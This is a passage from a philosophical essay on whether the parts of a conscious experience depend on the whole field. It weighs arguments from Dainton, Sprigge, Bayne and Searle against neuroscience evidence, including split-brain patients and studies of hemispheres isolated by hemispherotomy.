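However, we need not reject global character because of this objection. Whenever two things are related, each has a corresponding relational property. If Jim loves Mary, Jim has the property of loving Mary. Similarly, the hearing of the bell has the property of occurring together with the sight of a tree. An atomist can agree to call this property part of the hearing's character, as long as nobody assumes that it makes the bell sound different.

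### Why a heap of stones is not holistic

If we accept global character on these terms, the conclusion may seem trivial. We could count lying beside the other stones in its heap as part of a stone's "complete character", and add that a stone has its complete character essentially. It would then follow that no stone could have been in a different heap, or on its own. But this would follow from how we had chosen to describe stones, and we would learn nothing new about heaps.

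The holist can answer that a stone can be fully described as it is in itself without mentioning its neighbours, whereas describing an experience means saying what it is like for someone to have it. The listener cannot have this experience of the bell without also seeing the tree. This gives step 4 some support that it would not have for stones.

It gives less support to step 5. That step is plausible when "character" means local character, since an experience of a lower or softer sound would naturally count as a different hearing, but much less plausible when "character" also includes everything that accompanies the sound. If the listener had shut her eyes a moment earlier, it would be natural to say that she would have had the same experience of the bell without the experience of the tree. Saying that she would have had a different hearing merely because the tree was missing assumes something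 very close to the conclusion.

Bayne's way of counting experiences does not obviously help the holist. He recognises that counting by subject, time and phenomenal property can give too few experiences. Someone who sees two blue patches seems to have two experiences of blue, but only one colour. He therefore suggests using only the most specific phenomenal properties, such as blue at a particular place. A holist might suggest that "the sound of a bell heard together with the sight of a tree" is more specific than "the sound of a bell", and so is the property to use.

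But adding detail to a description does not always make it a more specific description of the same quality. Specifying a sound's pitch or loudness does, because sounds differ as sounds in these ways. By the Indifference Principle, a bell heard with a tree in view and a bell heard in darkness need not differ as sounds. Mentioning the tree adds a fact about what accompanies the sound. An atomist can therefore use the most specific auditory properties without including the tree among them.

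Dainton concedes that if we count experiences by their local properties alone, "holism does not enter the picture". Including global character makes the test of identity much stricter, and he admits that the resulting concept of an experience is somewhat idiosyncratic and has no practical use. He still thinks it captures a universal fact about how the parts of experience are related, which no one studying unity should ignore. That is a reason to mention global character in a full description, but it does not make global character essential to each part in any sense that an atomist must accept.

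The same point applies to types. If we count global character as part of what the hearing is like, deep dependence is trivially true, and an atomist has no reason to deny it. If we count only how the bell sounds, deep dependence would refute atomism, but the argument from unity doesn't support deep dependence in this sense.

### Global character and repeatable qualities

A further objection is that Dainton's local characters look very much like the repeatable elements that atomists believe in. He describes each global character by listing local characters, and it is hard to see how else he could do it. If the global character of the hearing included that of the seeing, which in turn included that of the hearing, the description would be circular. He therefore needs kinds of sound and sight that he can specify independently of each other. He also says that experiences of the same local character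 can occur with any number of different experiences.

The creature with ten tones and ten colours illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that none of its colours affects how any tone sounds. Its experiences then contain 20 local characters. Each tone can occur with ten colours and each colour with ten tones, so they contain 200 global characters, the same number as under complete deep dependence. But someone who knows the 20 local characters, and knows that any tone can go with any colour, can work out all 200 global ones, whereas under deep dependence she would need a further rule. The number of global characters is therefore as high as a holist could want, even though all the variety comes from combining 20 repeatable elements.

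The holist may reply that these elements are only abstractions. The listener experiences the sound of a bell together with the sight of a tree, and we arrive at "the sound of the bell" by ignoring everything else. In the same way, we can consider only the roundness of Hume's marble globe, although nobody could see roundness without any colour or shade. On this view, Dainton can use local characters to describe a total experience without implying that it was built from them.

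This is a fair answer to anyone who infers from the description that parts are more basic than wholes. But atomism requires only that the characters of parts could recur elsewhere, not that the parts be more basic. A quality we pick out by abstraction can still recur unchanged in many different experiences, and by the Indifference Principle the sound of the bell is such a quality. The comparison with roundness might suggest that the sound could not occur alone, but it would not show that the sound had to occur with an experience of a tree.

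### Sprigge's answer

Sprigge would reject the division on which these objections depend. He held that what a part is like in itself is not separate from how it is related to other parts. On his view, being part of this whole experience is already part of how the bell sounds to the listener. The sound does not have a complete character of its own, to which the presence of the tree merely adds a relation. If she heard a bell in another setting, the two sounds would have an "affinity", as he put it, but not exactly the same quality.

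If Sprigge is right, the objections about heaps and repeatable qualities both fail, because being heard with the tree is not an extra property of the sound that someone chose to include in the description, and there is no purely local sound that could recur elsewhere. He also does not have to explain affinity by a shared element if Hume was right about the resemblance between blue and green.

The answer therefore seems coherent, but Sprigge still needs evidence that it is true. This is harder to provide because he grants, in the 1983 passage, that "the same identical shape and pattern of colour" can be present in a different whole. If he means the shape and colours that the viewer experiences, he has conceded that some experienced qualities can recur, and an atomist can use these as her basic elements. If he means only the paint on the canvas, he has conceded nothing about experience, but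 he must then show that the experienced colours differ slightly in every setting.

The unity of consciousness does not help Sprigge show that co-consciousness changes local character. Dainton's argument assumes the opposite, so it cannot support that conclusion. Sprigge could drop the assumption, but the fact that the listener has the two experiences together would not show that the bell sounds different because of the tree. He would again have to rely on introspection, where he thought he found such differences and Dainton did not.

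In *Combining Minds*, Roelofs proposes an intermediate view, on which each experience in a unified field has a character that indicates the other experiences it is unified with. Roelofs compares this to *amodal perception*, in which people perceive the hidden parts of things. For example, a cat behind a fence looks like a whole cat, although only strips of it are visible. If the hearing of the bell similarly indicates the sight of the tree, their unity makes a difference to the hearing itself, and not only to the larger experience that contains both.

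Such a difference might still be less than a holist wants. Separate strips of fur could look like parts of a whole cat even if there were no cat. If an experience could likewise indicate another experience that did not exist, a sound might have this same character with no tree in view, and so its character would depend only shallowly on the sight of the tree. A holist could insist that this kind of indication can never be mistaken, but she would then have to explain why it differs from the perception of hidden objects, which can be. The easiest explanation is that the indication simply consists in the sound's being experienced together with the tree, which would return her to Dainton's global character.

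An atomist can accept that a part of experience has a global character, even one that differs whenever any other part of the total experience differs. If the listener opens her eyes, her hearing of the bell acquires a global character that it could not have had in darkness. But the atomist must reject the further claim that the local character of her hearing, including the bell's pitch, loudness and timbre, is fixed by what else she experiences at the time.

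## Whether a part is conscious only within the whole field

Brains respond to many sounds that nobody experiences, so we can ask why the listener's hearing of the bell is conscious at all, apart from how the bell sounds to her. One answer is that consciousness is *field-dependent*, meaning that her hearing, like any other part, is conscious only because it belongs to a total experience. The opposing answer is that the hearing is conscious in its own right, whether or not it is joined to anything else.

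These are the answers that *The Quilt of Consciousness* calls holism and atomism, and each can be combined with either view about character:

| | The bell could sound exactly like this in a different whole | The bell could sound exactly like this only in a whole of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| The hearing is conscious only as part of a field | She needs some field or other to hear this sound, and many would do | She needs a field of one particular kind to hear this sound |
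| The hearing is conscious in its own right | She could hear this sound with or without other experiences | She could hear the bell with nothing else, but it would not sound like this |

In the top left combination, the sound needs some whole field of experience but no particular one, just as a dent needs some sheet of metal but no particular one. The bottom right combination is stranger but seems coherent. The brain's machinery for hearing might produce conscious experiences on its own, but their quality might still vary with everything else the person experiences, so that this exact sound never occurs without the experience of a tree.

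Bayne belongs in the top left box. He defends field-dependence but grants that many finely specified kinds of experience can occur in different total experiences. His example in *Conscious States and Conscious Creatures* (Bayne 2007) is his own toothache, which he thinks could exist in any of a vast number of settings. He allows for a few exceptions, such as bodily sensations that may require an experience of one's body as a whole. An atomist about character can therefore agree with almost everything Bayne says.

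### Building blocks or a single field

Searle (2000), in *Consciousness*, treats the two answers as rival hypotheses for science to decide, and describes a test. Researchers would take a patient who is totally unconscious, but alive and with a brain otherwise working normally, and trigger the brain activity that goes with an experience of red. If a conscious field consists of building blocks, the patient should suddenly experience red and nothing else. Searle doubts this. He thinks only a brain that is already conscious can experience red, and that the red is a modification of the existing field.

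He illustrates the idea with someone who wakes from a dreamless sleep in a completely dark room. She is conscious, although she has almost nothing to perceive. When she turns on the light, the visual experiences change the form of her existing field rather than being added to it as separate items.

The example supports Searle less than it may seem to. The person in the dark feels the bed beneath her and the covers over her, and is presumably in some mood. A building-block theorist can say that waking produced these few experiences and that the light added more.

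The result of the test would also be hard to interpret. If the researchers trigger everything sufficient for an experience of red, the patient will experience red whichever theory is true. If they trigger only the activity specific to red and the patient experiences nothing, a building-block theorist can say that this activity needed further support, just as a lamp needs electricity.

Bayne states the disagreement more precisely. The *minimal neural correlate* of an experience is the smallest part of the brain's activity that goes with it. Let H be the activity specific to hearing the bell, S the activity specific to seeing the tree, and F some activity that all of a person's experiences share. The two theories then differ as follows:

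| | Correlate of hearing the bell | Correlate of seeing the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | H | S |
| Unified field | H and F | S and F |

Both sides can agree that a person hears nothing unless her brainstem is active, but they disagree about what the brainstem contributes. It may merely switch on the cortex, the brain's outer layer, in which case its activity is a cause of the experience and does not belong in the table. Or it may be part of what makes up the experience, in which case it belongs to F. A cause and a component can both be present whenever the experience is, so talk of correlates makes these two possibilities hard to separate, as Bayne admits in a note.

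One might object that F could be active without H, S or anything similar, leaving the person conscious of nothing in particular. Bayne replies that there would be nothing it is like to be in that condition. On his account, an experience requires both F and some specific content. His field therefore differs from Searle's, which is already conscious before the light goes on.

If H and F together are enough for hearing the bell, someone might hear the bell and experience nothing else, because H might be the only content in her field at the time. An experience that is field-dependent in Bayne's sense depends on whatever produces a field, but it need not depend on other experiences. Bayne does suspect that some experiences cannot occur alone. For example, a pain in the leg may be possible only with some sense of one's body. But that is a separate claim about pains, and the table does not support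 it.

Geoffrey Lee (not the Andrew Lee who argued for hidden structure in experience) describes a stronger view in *Experiences and their Parts* (2014). On this view, the parts of a field of awareness are mere modifications of the whole, and so depend on it for their existence. He warns that people tend to assume anyone who rejects the view must believe in building blocks. But "building block" suggests several theses at once, and a philosopher can reject the holistic field without accepting them.

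The bricks of a wall exist before the wall does, can survive its demolition, and need mortar to hold them together. Someone might deny that the hearing of the bell depends on the whole field for its existence, and also deny that it existed before it joined the field or that anything like mortar holds it there. She might think that the hearing and the seeing occur together, and that neither the parts nor the whole is more basic. Arguments that the parts of experience are not like bricks would not count against her view.

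Peressini (2018) goes further than Searle or Bayne in the other direction. *There is nothing it is like to see red* argues that "what it is like" describes a conscious being, not its individual states. If he is right, it makes little sense to ask whether the hearing of the bell would be conscious by itself, since only the listener is conscious in this sense. Bayne also thinks the creature's consciousness comes first. He compares being conscious to being coloured, and having a particular experience to being red. But he sees no reason to deny that there are experiences of red, just as we can still say that someone with a single complex state of belief believes that dogs are mammals.

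### Fragments that nobody has found

Bayne's main argument for field-dependence starts from the claim that everything a person experiences at a time belongs to a single total experience. *Motivating the Unity Thesis* says that this claim owes its plausibility largely to introspection. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A person's experiences at any one time are parts of a single total experience.
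2. If each of them were conscious independently, the brain would need a mechanism to bring them together.
3. Such a mechanism would sometimes fail, and leave experiences that belonged to no total experience.
4. Neurologists have found no patients with such stray experiences.
5. So there is probably no such mechanism, and the experiences are not conscious independently.

If Bayne is right, no mechanism is needed to join the parts of experience, because whatever makes them conscious also makes them parts of one field. *The Quilt of Consciousness* compares the parts to the organs of a body, which develop together and do not have to be assembled.

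Some disorders look like counterexamples. People with *apperceptive agnosia*, for instance, can see the parts of a cup but cannot see them as making up a cup. Bayne replies that such a person has lost the ability to combine information about an object, but still sees all the parts together within one total experience.

Split-brain patients are a harder case. Surgeons have cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of these patients' brains, usually to treat epilepsy. In one kind of experiment, researchers show a patient the word "key-ring" so that "key" reaches only the right half of her brain and "ring" only the left. She typically says she saw "ring", while her left hand picks out a picture of a key. Many researchers conclude that she has two streams of consciousness. Bayne prefers the idea that she has a single stream that switches between the two halves as each becomes more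 active. This would help explain why such patients behave normally in everyday life.

He adds that two streams would not help the building-block theorist much, because nobody thinks that an ordinary person's experience consists of exactly two blocks, one for each half of the brain. The surgery would have split consciousness where there was no division before.

The fourth step is open to question because it is unclear how anyone would recognise a stray experience. Suppose the mechanism failed for the listener's experience of hearing the bell. That experience would no longer be together with her thoughts or her intention to speak, so she might well say that she had heard nothing, and a neurologist would probably conclude that she was deaf.

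Two conditions at least fit this description. Searle describes a patient known as DB, who had damage to the part of the cortex that first receives signals from the eyes. When researchers showed him an X or an O in the affected part of his visual field, he denied seeing anything but nearly always guessed correctly which it was. In *perceptual extinction*, patients miss an object on one side when there is another on the opposite side. Geraint Rees and colleagues found that the missed object could still produce strong activity in visual areas of the brain.

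Most researchers think that these patients do not experience what they deny seeing. The philosopher Ned Block has suggested that the patients may consciously experience the missed objects but be unable to report them. Bayne thinks this is possible, though he assumes the opposite. Even if Block is right, the unreported experience might still be part of the patient's total experience rather than separate from it. His suggestion therefore helps building-block theorists only to defend their view, since it gives them no example of a separate fragment of experience.

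The lack of known fragments is strong evidence for the field theory only if it would be unlikely on the building-block theory. To use invented figures, suppose that neurologists would certainly have found no fragments if the field theory were true, and that there is a 90 per cent chance they would have found none if the building-block theory were true, because fragments would be rare and nearly undetectable. Finding none then multiplies the odds in favour of the field theory by 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If that chance were only 20 per cent, the odds would rise fivefold. Bayne needs a figure closer to 20 per cent, but he does not explain how a neurologist would notice a fragment.

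The second step is also open to question. Lee's warning applies here, because only someone who thinks of experiences as bricks has an obvious need for something to hold them together. Nobody looks for a mechanism that joins the cupfuls in Dainton's mass of water. Perhaps experiences in one normally connected brain are likewise together unless something separates them. If so, cutting the fibres between the two halves might produce two streams without damaging any mechanism for uniting experiences.

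### Waking up all at once

Bayne has two further arguments that do not depend on finding fragments. First, when people wake or fall asleep, their sight, hearing and emotions usually return or fade together rather than one after another. Second, dreaming or delirium usually affects all of a person's senses. If a separate mechanism produced each kind of experience, one might expect these experiences to start and stop separately.

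Bayne allows his opponents the reply that all conscious states might depend on a common supply, much as household appliances with their own separate mechanisms all stop when the power station fails. He thinks this explanation is less straightforward than his own, and perhaps it is, but we still have to ask whether the brainstem is a power supply for experiences or an ingredient of them. The facts about waking show that experiences share something, but not that what they share is part of the experiences themselves. There may also be exceptions, such as a daydreamer who has ordinary and dreamlike experiences at once, though Bayne thinks these are unusual.

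The other argument concerns competition. According to the neuroscientist Christof Koch, groups of contents compete to become conscious, and the winner need not be strongly active as long as it is more active than its rivals. Even a strong signal may therefore fail to become conscious if the brain is busy enough. This would be surprising if each sense produced its experiences by itself. A building-block theorist could reply that each sense has a mechanism that can produce experiences by itself, even though the other mechanisms affect whether it does. Bayne answers that mechanisms so dependent on one another may amount to a single mechanism. If he is right, the difference between the two theories depends partly on how one counts mechanisms, which weakens both the argument and the reply.

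### Small consciousnesses in the visual brain

Zeki and Bartels are the clearest defenders of independent units. They think each node of the visual system has its own micro-consciousness, and a later process brings these experiences together. In a passage Searle quotes, they write that consciousness "is not a unitary faculty" and consists of many micro-consciousnesses. Searle asks who experiences these, and what it would be like for one to exist on its own.

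Some of Zeki's evidence comes from a 1997 experiment in which he and Konstantinos Moutoussis showed people a pattern that kept changing both its colour and its direction of movement. People matched colours to directions as if they saw each change of direction about 80 milliseconds later than a simultaneous change of colour. Zeki concluded that people become conscious of colour before motion.

Other researchers have found the same mismatch but disagree about its cause. In 2002 Shin'ya Nishida and Alan Johnston reported that it appeared when the changes were rapid but not when they were slow, and that people were not correspondingly slower to react to a change of direction. They proposed that people pair the wrong moments when they compare a rapidly changing colour with a rapidly changing movement. If so, neither experience has to come first.

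Even if Zeki is right about the delay, the delay does not show that the colour is conscious independently. A person who sees the new colour 80 milliseconds before the new direction of motion is also feeling her chair and hearing the room when she sees it. The colour would have joined her total experience before the motion did, which field-dependence allows.

*The Quilt of Consciousness* raises a different objection, about *feature binding*, the process that assigns features to the right objects. When someone looks at a grey donkey carrying a child in a blue jacket, the viewer's brain has to represent the donkey as grey and the jacket as blue. The psychologist Anne Treisman thought it impossible even to imagine seeing a colour or shape that belonged to nothing. If features become conscious only after binding, then Zeki and Bartels are wrong to believe that binding joins features that are already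 conscious.

This objection is plausible for sight. Bayne is less sure about other kinds of experience, because a vague anxiety may not be attached to any object, and it is unclear what the features of a smell would be. He also points out that the brain can bind features without consciousness. A written word that a person does not consciously see can help her recognise a related word, which requires her brain to have put the parts of the first word together. So binding does not make something conscious, even if most visual features have to be bound first. The objection also affects only very small units, so an atomist who starts with whole seen objects can accept it.

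### Scattered activity and area MT

The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher gave a more general argument for independent units in 2001. Experiments had linked awareness of different things to activity in many parts of the cortex. She thought this fitted badly with the old idea of a single system for consciousness, and proposed that the neural correlates of awareness of a visual attribute lie "in the very neural structure that perceptually analyzes that attribute". She did not claim to have ruled out a single system, since the scattered activity might carry information that later reaches one.

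Bayne's reply uses the example of MT, an area of the visual cortex whose activity is closely connected with seeing motion. An experimenter who wants to change a person's experience of motion and leave the rest alone should interfere with MT. Interfering with the brainstem could also abolish the experience of motion, but it might abolish every other experience too. *The Quilt of Consciousness* therefore distinguishes the following:

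- The *total correlate* of an experience is the least neural activity that is sufficient for it.
- The *differentiating correlate* is the component that accounts for its content, such as activity in MT for an experience of motion.
- The *non-differentiating correlate* is the rest, which the person's other experiences share.

The distinction is a matter of degree, since some activity may be common to all visual experiences but absent from emotions.

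The experiments Kanwisher relied on compared one content of consciousness with another in people who were already awake, and so could reveal only differentiating correlates. A slice of MT kept in a bottle would presumably produce no experience of motion, however much current ran through it. Kanwisher's conclusion requires total correlates to be scattered, and the scattering of differentiating correlates does not show that they are.

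This is a good reply, and Bayne concludes from it only that the evidence from local brain activity does not support atomism. The example of the bottle does not support field-dependence either, because a building-block theorist can agree that the slice needs support from other tissue but deny that this support is part of the experience. Other researchers draw nearly the same distinction but call the two components "core" and "enabling" correlates. Bayne dislikes these terms because they suggest that the local activity is mainly responsible for the experience. His own terms are more neutral, so they do not settle the question.

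### Separate effects and missing elements

An atomist may argue that a toothache and thirst must be distinct units because one sends a person to the dentist and the other sends her to the fridge. Bayne answers that an object's weight and colour also have different effects, although nobody had to join them together and neither could exist without the object. Beliefs may work in the same way. Some philosophers think that a person has a single belief state that covers everything she believes. Even on this view, what she believes about Timbuktu would affect her travel plans without affecting how she makes scrambled eggs.

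The reply shows that parts of experience don't have to exist separately just because they have separate effects. It is also compatible with the parts being largely independent, since a researcher could still study what thirst does without studying toothache.

The last argument for independent units relies on subtraction. We can imagine a total experience exactly like the listener's on the bench, except that her knee does not ache. This smaller experience could be a complete conscious field. The atomist concludes that it must already be an independent unit when it occurs together with the ache.

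Bayne rejects the last step by comparing experiences to football matches. If the referee of a match with five minutes of stoppage time had blown the final whistle a minute earlier, there would have been a complete match with four minutes of stoppage time. It does not follow that the actual match contains that shorter match as a unit, plus an extra minute. Similarly, something that could have been a complete experience need not be one when it is part of a larger experience.

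He also thinks the argument has an odd result. The experience without the ache might be a complete field, but the ache alone might not be if it requires some sense of one's body. The atomist would then have to say that the listener's experience consists of one independent unit and one part that is not a unit, although both contribute to what it is like to be her.

An atomist about character has little reason to resist these replies. She can still use subtraction to show the more modest claim that the bell could sound the same without the ache, and Bayne agrees that many qualities can recur in this way. Subtraction is less useful for showing that the sound could occur alone. One can imagine removing the ache, then the tree, then the mood and the pressure of the bench. The two sides disagree about whether the final step, which leaves only the sound, is possible. The early steps seem easy because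 so much else remains, so their ease does not settle the disagreement.

### What has happened to the theories

Bayne thought his view fitted best with the work of Giulio Tononi. In a theory Tononi developed with Gerald Edelman in the 1990s, consciousness depends on a changing cluster of activity that runs in loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Anything that joins the loops becomes conscious together with everything else in them. If the strong activity in patients with extinction has not joined the loops, this would also explain why it is not enough for an experience. Bayne regarded global workspace theory as another field theory, but found it less attractive because he thought people can be conscious with little ability to plan or reason.

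Tononi's ideas have since grown into *integrated information theory*, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of unified causal structure and locates it mainly towards the back of the cortex. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of this theory and of global workspace theory, published a test of the two theories against each other in *Nature*. The two sides had agreed in advance on what each theory predicted. The experimenters recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

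Neither theory did well on every prediction. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the cortex while a picture remained in view, but the experimenters did not find it. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity when the picture disappeared, but this was generally missing. The front of the brain also carried less information about some aspects of the pictures than workspace theory required.

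These results bear very little on field-dependence. Everyone in the experiment was awake, and the analyses mostly concerned which picture a person saw and for how long. According to Searle and Bayne, such research can find differentiating correlates but not whatever a person's experiences have in common. Bayne also counted both theories as field theories, so clear support for either would not have refuted the building-block view. The missing synchrony is a problem for one account of how the brain unifies an experience, but the brain might do so in another way.

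Studies of anaesthesia bear more directly on the question, because they compare being conscious with not being conscious. In 2000, Michael Alkire and colleagues described anaesthetics as flicking a switch in the connections between thalamus and cortex. This suggests that experiences have a common basis, but a building-block theorist would also expect to find a switch. To decide between the theories, researchers would have to activate one small part of an unconscious patient's brain, as in Searle's test, and find out whether she experienced anything. If she later reported a flash of red, that would count against Searle only if the stimulation had not woken the rest of her brain. If she reported nothing, she might have had no experience, or one that left no memory.

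## Whether a component could have the experience on its own

Searle's patient could at least say, once she was awake, whether she had seen red. A piece of brain that a surgeon has cut off from everything else could never report anything. Holism might seem to offer a way round this difficulty, because a holist can argue about the piece without waiting for evidence from it. Take the tissue that supports the listener's hearing of the bell, and suppose that a surgeon isolates it and keeps it working:

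1. Before the operation, the tissue contributes an experience with a certain character, the exact way the bell sounds to the listener.
2. An experience with that character can occur only in a whole of a certain kind, such as one that includes the sight of a tree.
3. After the operation, the tissue no longer contributes to a whole of that kind.
4. So the isolated tissue has no experience with that character.

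The conclusion follows, but it requires the deep dependence claimed in step 2, and shallow dependence would not be enough. If seeing the tree only makes the bell sound softer, cutting the tissue off from the visual areas might make the bell sound louder. But the surgeon could then weaken the signal entering the tissue until its activity matched what it had been before. Shallow dependence gives no reason to think the original sound would be missing in that case.

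Even if the dependence is deep, the isolated piece of brain may support everything the character depends on. Perhaps nothing can look brown unless something brighter is also in view. A surgeon who isolated only the tissue for a brown patch would separate it from the tissue for its bright neighbour. But if the surgeon isolated all the visual areas together, the two would remain connected, and step 3 would be false. The most plausible cases of deep dependence involve small wholes, such as a colour and its surround, and a large piece of brain might support all of them. Only someone who thinks that each part depends on the entire field can use the argument against pieces of every size.

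### From a missing character to no experience

The argument's conclusion is only that the tissue lacks an experience of one particular character, so it might still have an experience of a different character. In the example of the creature with two senses, complete deep dependence gave each of the ten tones ten different sounds, one for each colour. If the creature could also hear with no colour in view, each tone might have an eleventh sound. In that case, isolating its hearing would remove all 100 original sounds and leave ten new ones.

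To conclude that the isolated tissue experiences nothing, one needs field-dependence as the first premise:

1. Nothing is conscious except as part of a total experience.
2. The isolated tissue does not belong to a total experience, and it does not produce one of its own.
3. So the isolated tissue has no experience.

The second premise has to cover both possibilities because, on Bayne's account, a field might contain only one thing. If the surgeon also preserved the activity that all of a person's experiences share, the tissue might have a very small field of its own, containing only a bell.

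How the bell sounds plays no part in this argument. So if the isolated tissue has no experience, the reason has nothing to do with whether the bell's sound depends on the tree.

Holism also does not settle which physical system supports a total experience. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) contrasts externalists, who think that the physical basis of consciousness extends beyond the brain into the body and its surroundings, with internalists, who think that it lies entirely within the brain. An externalist would regard even a complete brain in a tank as a component cut off from the system it needs.

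That case has a partial precedent. In 2019 Vrselja and colleagues reported removing pigs' brains up to four hours after death and connecting them to a machine that supplied oxygen and nutrients. The machine restored circulation and many functions of the brain cells for several hours. The researchers found no organised activity across the brain, possibly because they had used a solution that suppresses neural activity.

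The argument about the bell also applies only to components that once contributed to somebody's experience. Researchers grow cerebral organoids, small structures that resemble parts of a developing brain, from stem cells. An organoid has never contributed to anyone's experience, so there is no earlier experience whose character it could keep or lose, and holism implies nothing about it.

Artificial systems raise both problems. To use the argument to decide whether the part of an AI system that processes sound could have experiences by itself, we would first need a reason to think that the whole system has experiences. We would also need to know whether the relevant whole is a single run of the program, one running copy of it, or everything on the machine. Holism about character does not help with either question, since it only concerns how the parts of an experience relate to the whole, given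 that there is an experience.

### A hemisphere left alive

Surgeons have isolated large parts of human brains. Some children with severe epilepsy have one badly damaged hemisphere that produces seizures drugs cannot control. In a *hemispherotomy*, the surgeon disconnects this hemisphere from the rest of the brain so that seizures can no longer spread from it, but leaves it in the skull with its blood supply. This isolates the hemisphere far more than split-brain surgery does, because both hemispheres of a split-brain patient remain connected to the deeper parts of the brain and to the body.

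After hemispherotomy, the patient is clearly conscious because one hemisphere is still connected. Bayne, Seth and Massimini asked whether the disconnected hemisphere might be conscious too. Its consciousness would be an *island of awareness*, their term for a stream of consciousness that isn't shaped by sensory input and can't be expressed through movement.

Brain scans gave the idea some support. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) scanned two boys about three years after surgery. In the isolated hemispheres, activity in areas that normally work together still rose and fell together, although blood flow was low. The researchers then used a computer program trained to distinguish 26 minimally conscious patients from 19 unresponsive ones. It gave the connected hemispheres a higher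 probability of being minimally conscious than the isolated ones.

That comparison is crude. The program had only two categories, both for severely impaired patients, and neither kind of patient is much like the older boy, who attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages. These scans also measure changes in blood, and the two hemispheres still shared a blood supply. In one boy, the cortex on the isolated side seemed connected to part of the cerebellum, but the researchers traced the apparent connection to signals from blood vessels.

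Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy and 24 healthy people to study the *default-mode network*, a group of brain areas that become more active when people daydream, remember or look ahead. They could examine the network in only eight of the isolated hemispheres, because the damage in the others covered too much of it. In those eight, areas within the network were still active together, as they are in healthy people. But in healthy people, activity in some other areas tends to fall when activity in the network rises, and this tendency was weaker in the isolated hemispheres.

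Bauer and colleagues do not claim to have found an island of awareness, because they regard an active default-mode network as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Even its necessity is disputable. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, point out that psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network while people have vivid experiences, and that the network can persist in deep sleep and under general anaesthesia.

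### What the isolated half is doing

Colombo and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the paper on islands of awareness, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of ten awake children before and after surgery. The surgery disconnected an entire hemisphere in seven of the children and a large region at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three. The later recordings took place 7 to 35 months after surgery.

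The researchers measured how the strength of the activity fell from slow rhythms to fast ones. Over the range they studied, the power *P* at frequency *f* roughly follows

*P*(*f*) = *c* × *f*ᵏ,

where *c* is a constant and *k*, the *spectral exponent*, is negative. The further *k* is below zero, the more the slow rhythms dominate, as they do in deep sleep and under deep anaesthesia. To interpret the children's values, the researchers compared them with recordings from 44 healthy children, awake and at three depths of sleep, called N1 (the lightest), N2 and N3.

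| | Cortex the surgeon isolated | Matching cortex on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | Between wakefulness and N1 | Closest to wakefulness |
| After surgery | Between N2 and N3 | Closest to wakefulness |

The exponent fell in the isolated cortex of all ten children. It fell in only five on the other side of the brain, where it did not change reliably overall. After surgery, nine of the ten isolated regions had values outside the range of the healthy children's waking recordings, and the tenth had a lower value than all but one of those recordings. So while each child was awake, part of the child's brain was in a state much like deep sleep, and it seems to have stayed that way for months or years.

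The resemblance to sleep was only partial. The slow waves were smaller and longer than in healthy sleepers, and there were no spindles, the brief bursts of faster rhythm that the thalamus normally helps to produce.

Holists about character should be careful about what they infer from these recordings. The surgeon separated the two hemispheres, so each lost whatever the other had contributed to the child's experience. But only the isolated cortex also lost its connections with the thalamus and brainstem, and only its activity slowed. Colombo and colleagues conclude that it slowed mainly because it lost input from those deeper structures, not because it lost the other hemisphere. If the isolated cortex is unconscious, that is probably because it lacks something that keeps cortex awake, not because its experiences could not occur without the other hemisphere's.

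This supports field-dependence if the deeper structures supply an ingredient of every experience, but not if they only trigger the right sort of activity. Scalp recordings cannot show which they do. Bayne and colleagues compare such a trigger to lightning that starts a forest fire, which a burning cigarette could have started just as well. If only a trigger is missing, electrical or chemical stimulation might wake the isolated cortex. They also suggest that both answers may be partly right, with the brainstem acting as a trigger and some parts of the thalamus belonging to the basis of consciousness itself.

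The recordings do not prove that the cortex is unconscious, either. Colombo and colleagues cite a large survey of sleep research in which people woken from N3 reported no experience only about 70 per cent of the time. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious although their brains produce strong slow waves. But researchers have linked small, shallow slow waves of local origin with the absence of dreams, and the waves in the isolated cortex seem to be of that kind. Colombo and colleagues therefore infer only that awareness is probably absent or reduced, and they call this inference provisional.

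A better test would be to stimulate the isolated cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex its response is. In intact brains, this method distinguishes dreaming from dreamless sleep quite well. Bauer's group and Colombo's group both recommend it. However, the pulse might provoke a seizure in tissue that the surgeon isolated because it was prone to them.

### If there were an island

Even if the test suggested that an isolated hemisphere was conscious, we would still not know what its experiences were like. Bayne and colleagues point out that researchers can sometimes infer what a person is seeing from her brain activity, but only because they have matched such activity with the experiences of people with typical brains. They doubt that the same matches would hold in an isolated hemisphere. A complete holist has a further reason for doubt, because a pattern of activity that went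 with a certain red in the intact brain might go with a different red once the rest of the field was gone.

So even the discovery of an island would not settle the dispute about character. An atomist could say that the hemisphere dreamed of exactly the red its owner used to see, and a holist could deny it, but the hemisphere could not report what it experienced.

Smell might bring researchers a little closer. In some patients the isolated cortex still receives signals from the olfactory bulb, which processes signals from the nose. Colombo and colleagues suggest testing whether this cortex can tell familiar odours from unfamiliar ones. A hemisphere that could smell but not see, hear or feel would be the nearest real counterpart to tissue that hears only a bell. But brains can discriminate between things without consciousness, so passing the test would not show that the hemisphere experienced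 the odour, let alone that the odour smelled as it had before.

The connected hemisphere is a more promising source of evidence because it belongs to someone who can talk. It too has been cut off from the other hemisphere, and both of the boys whom Blauwblomme and colleagues scanned were blind in half of the visual field after surgery. If complete deep dependence holds and the lost half contributed anything to their experience, nothing they see on the other side can look exactly as it did before. Small children could hardly say whether it does, but an adult could be asked, and the people in Bauer and colleagues' study were up to 49 years old when they had the operation. An adult's answer would have the same weakness as the test with the grey wall, since she would be comparing what she sees with what she remembers. The damaged hemisphere may also have contributed little to her experience by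 the time the surgeon isolated it.

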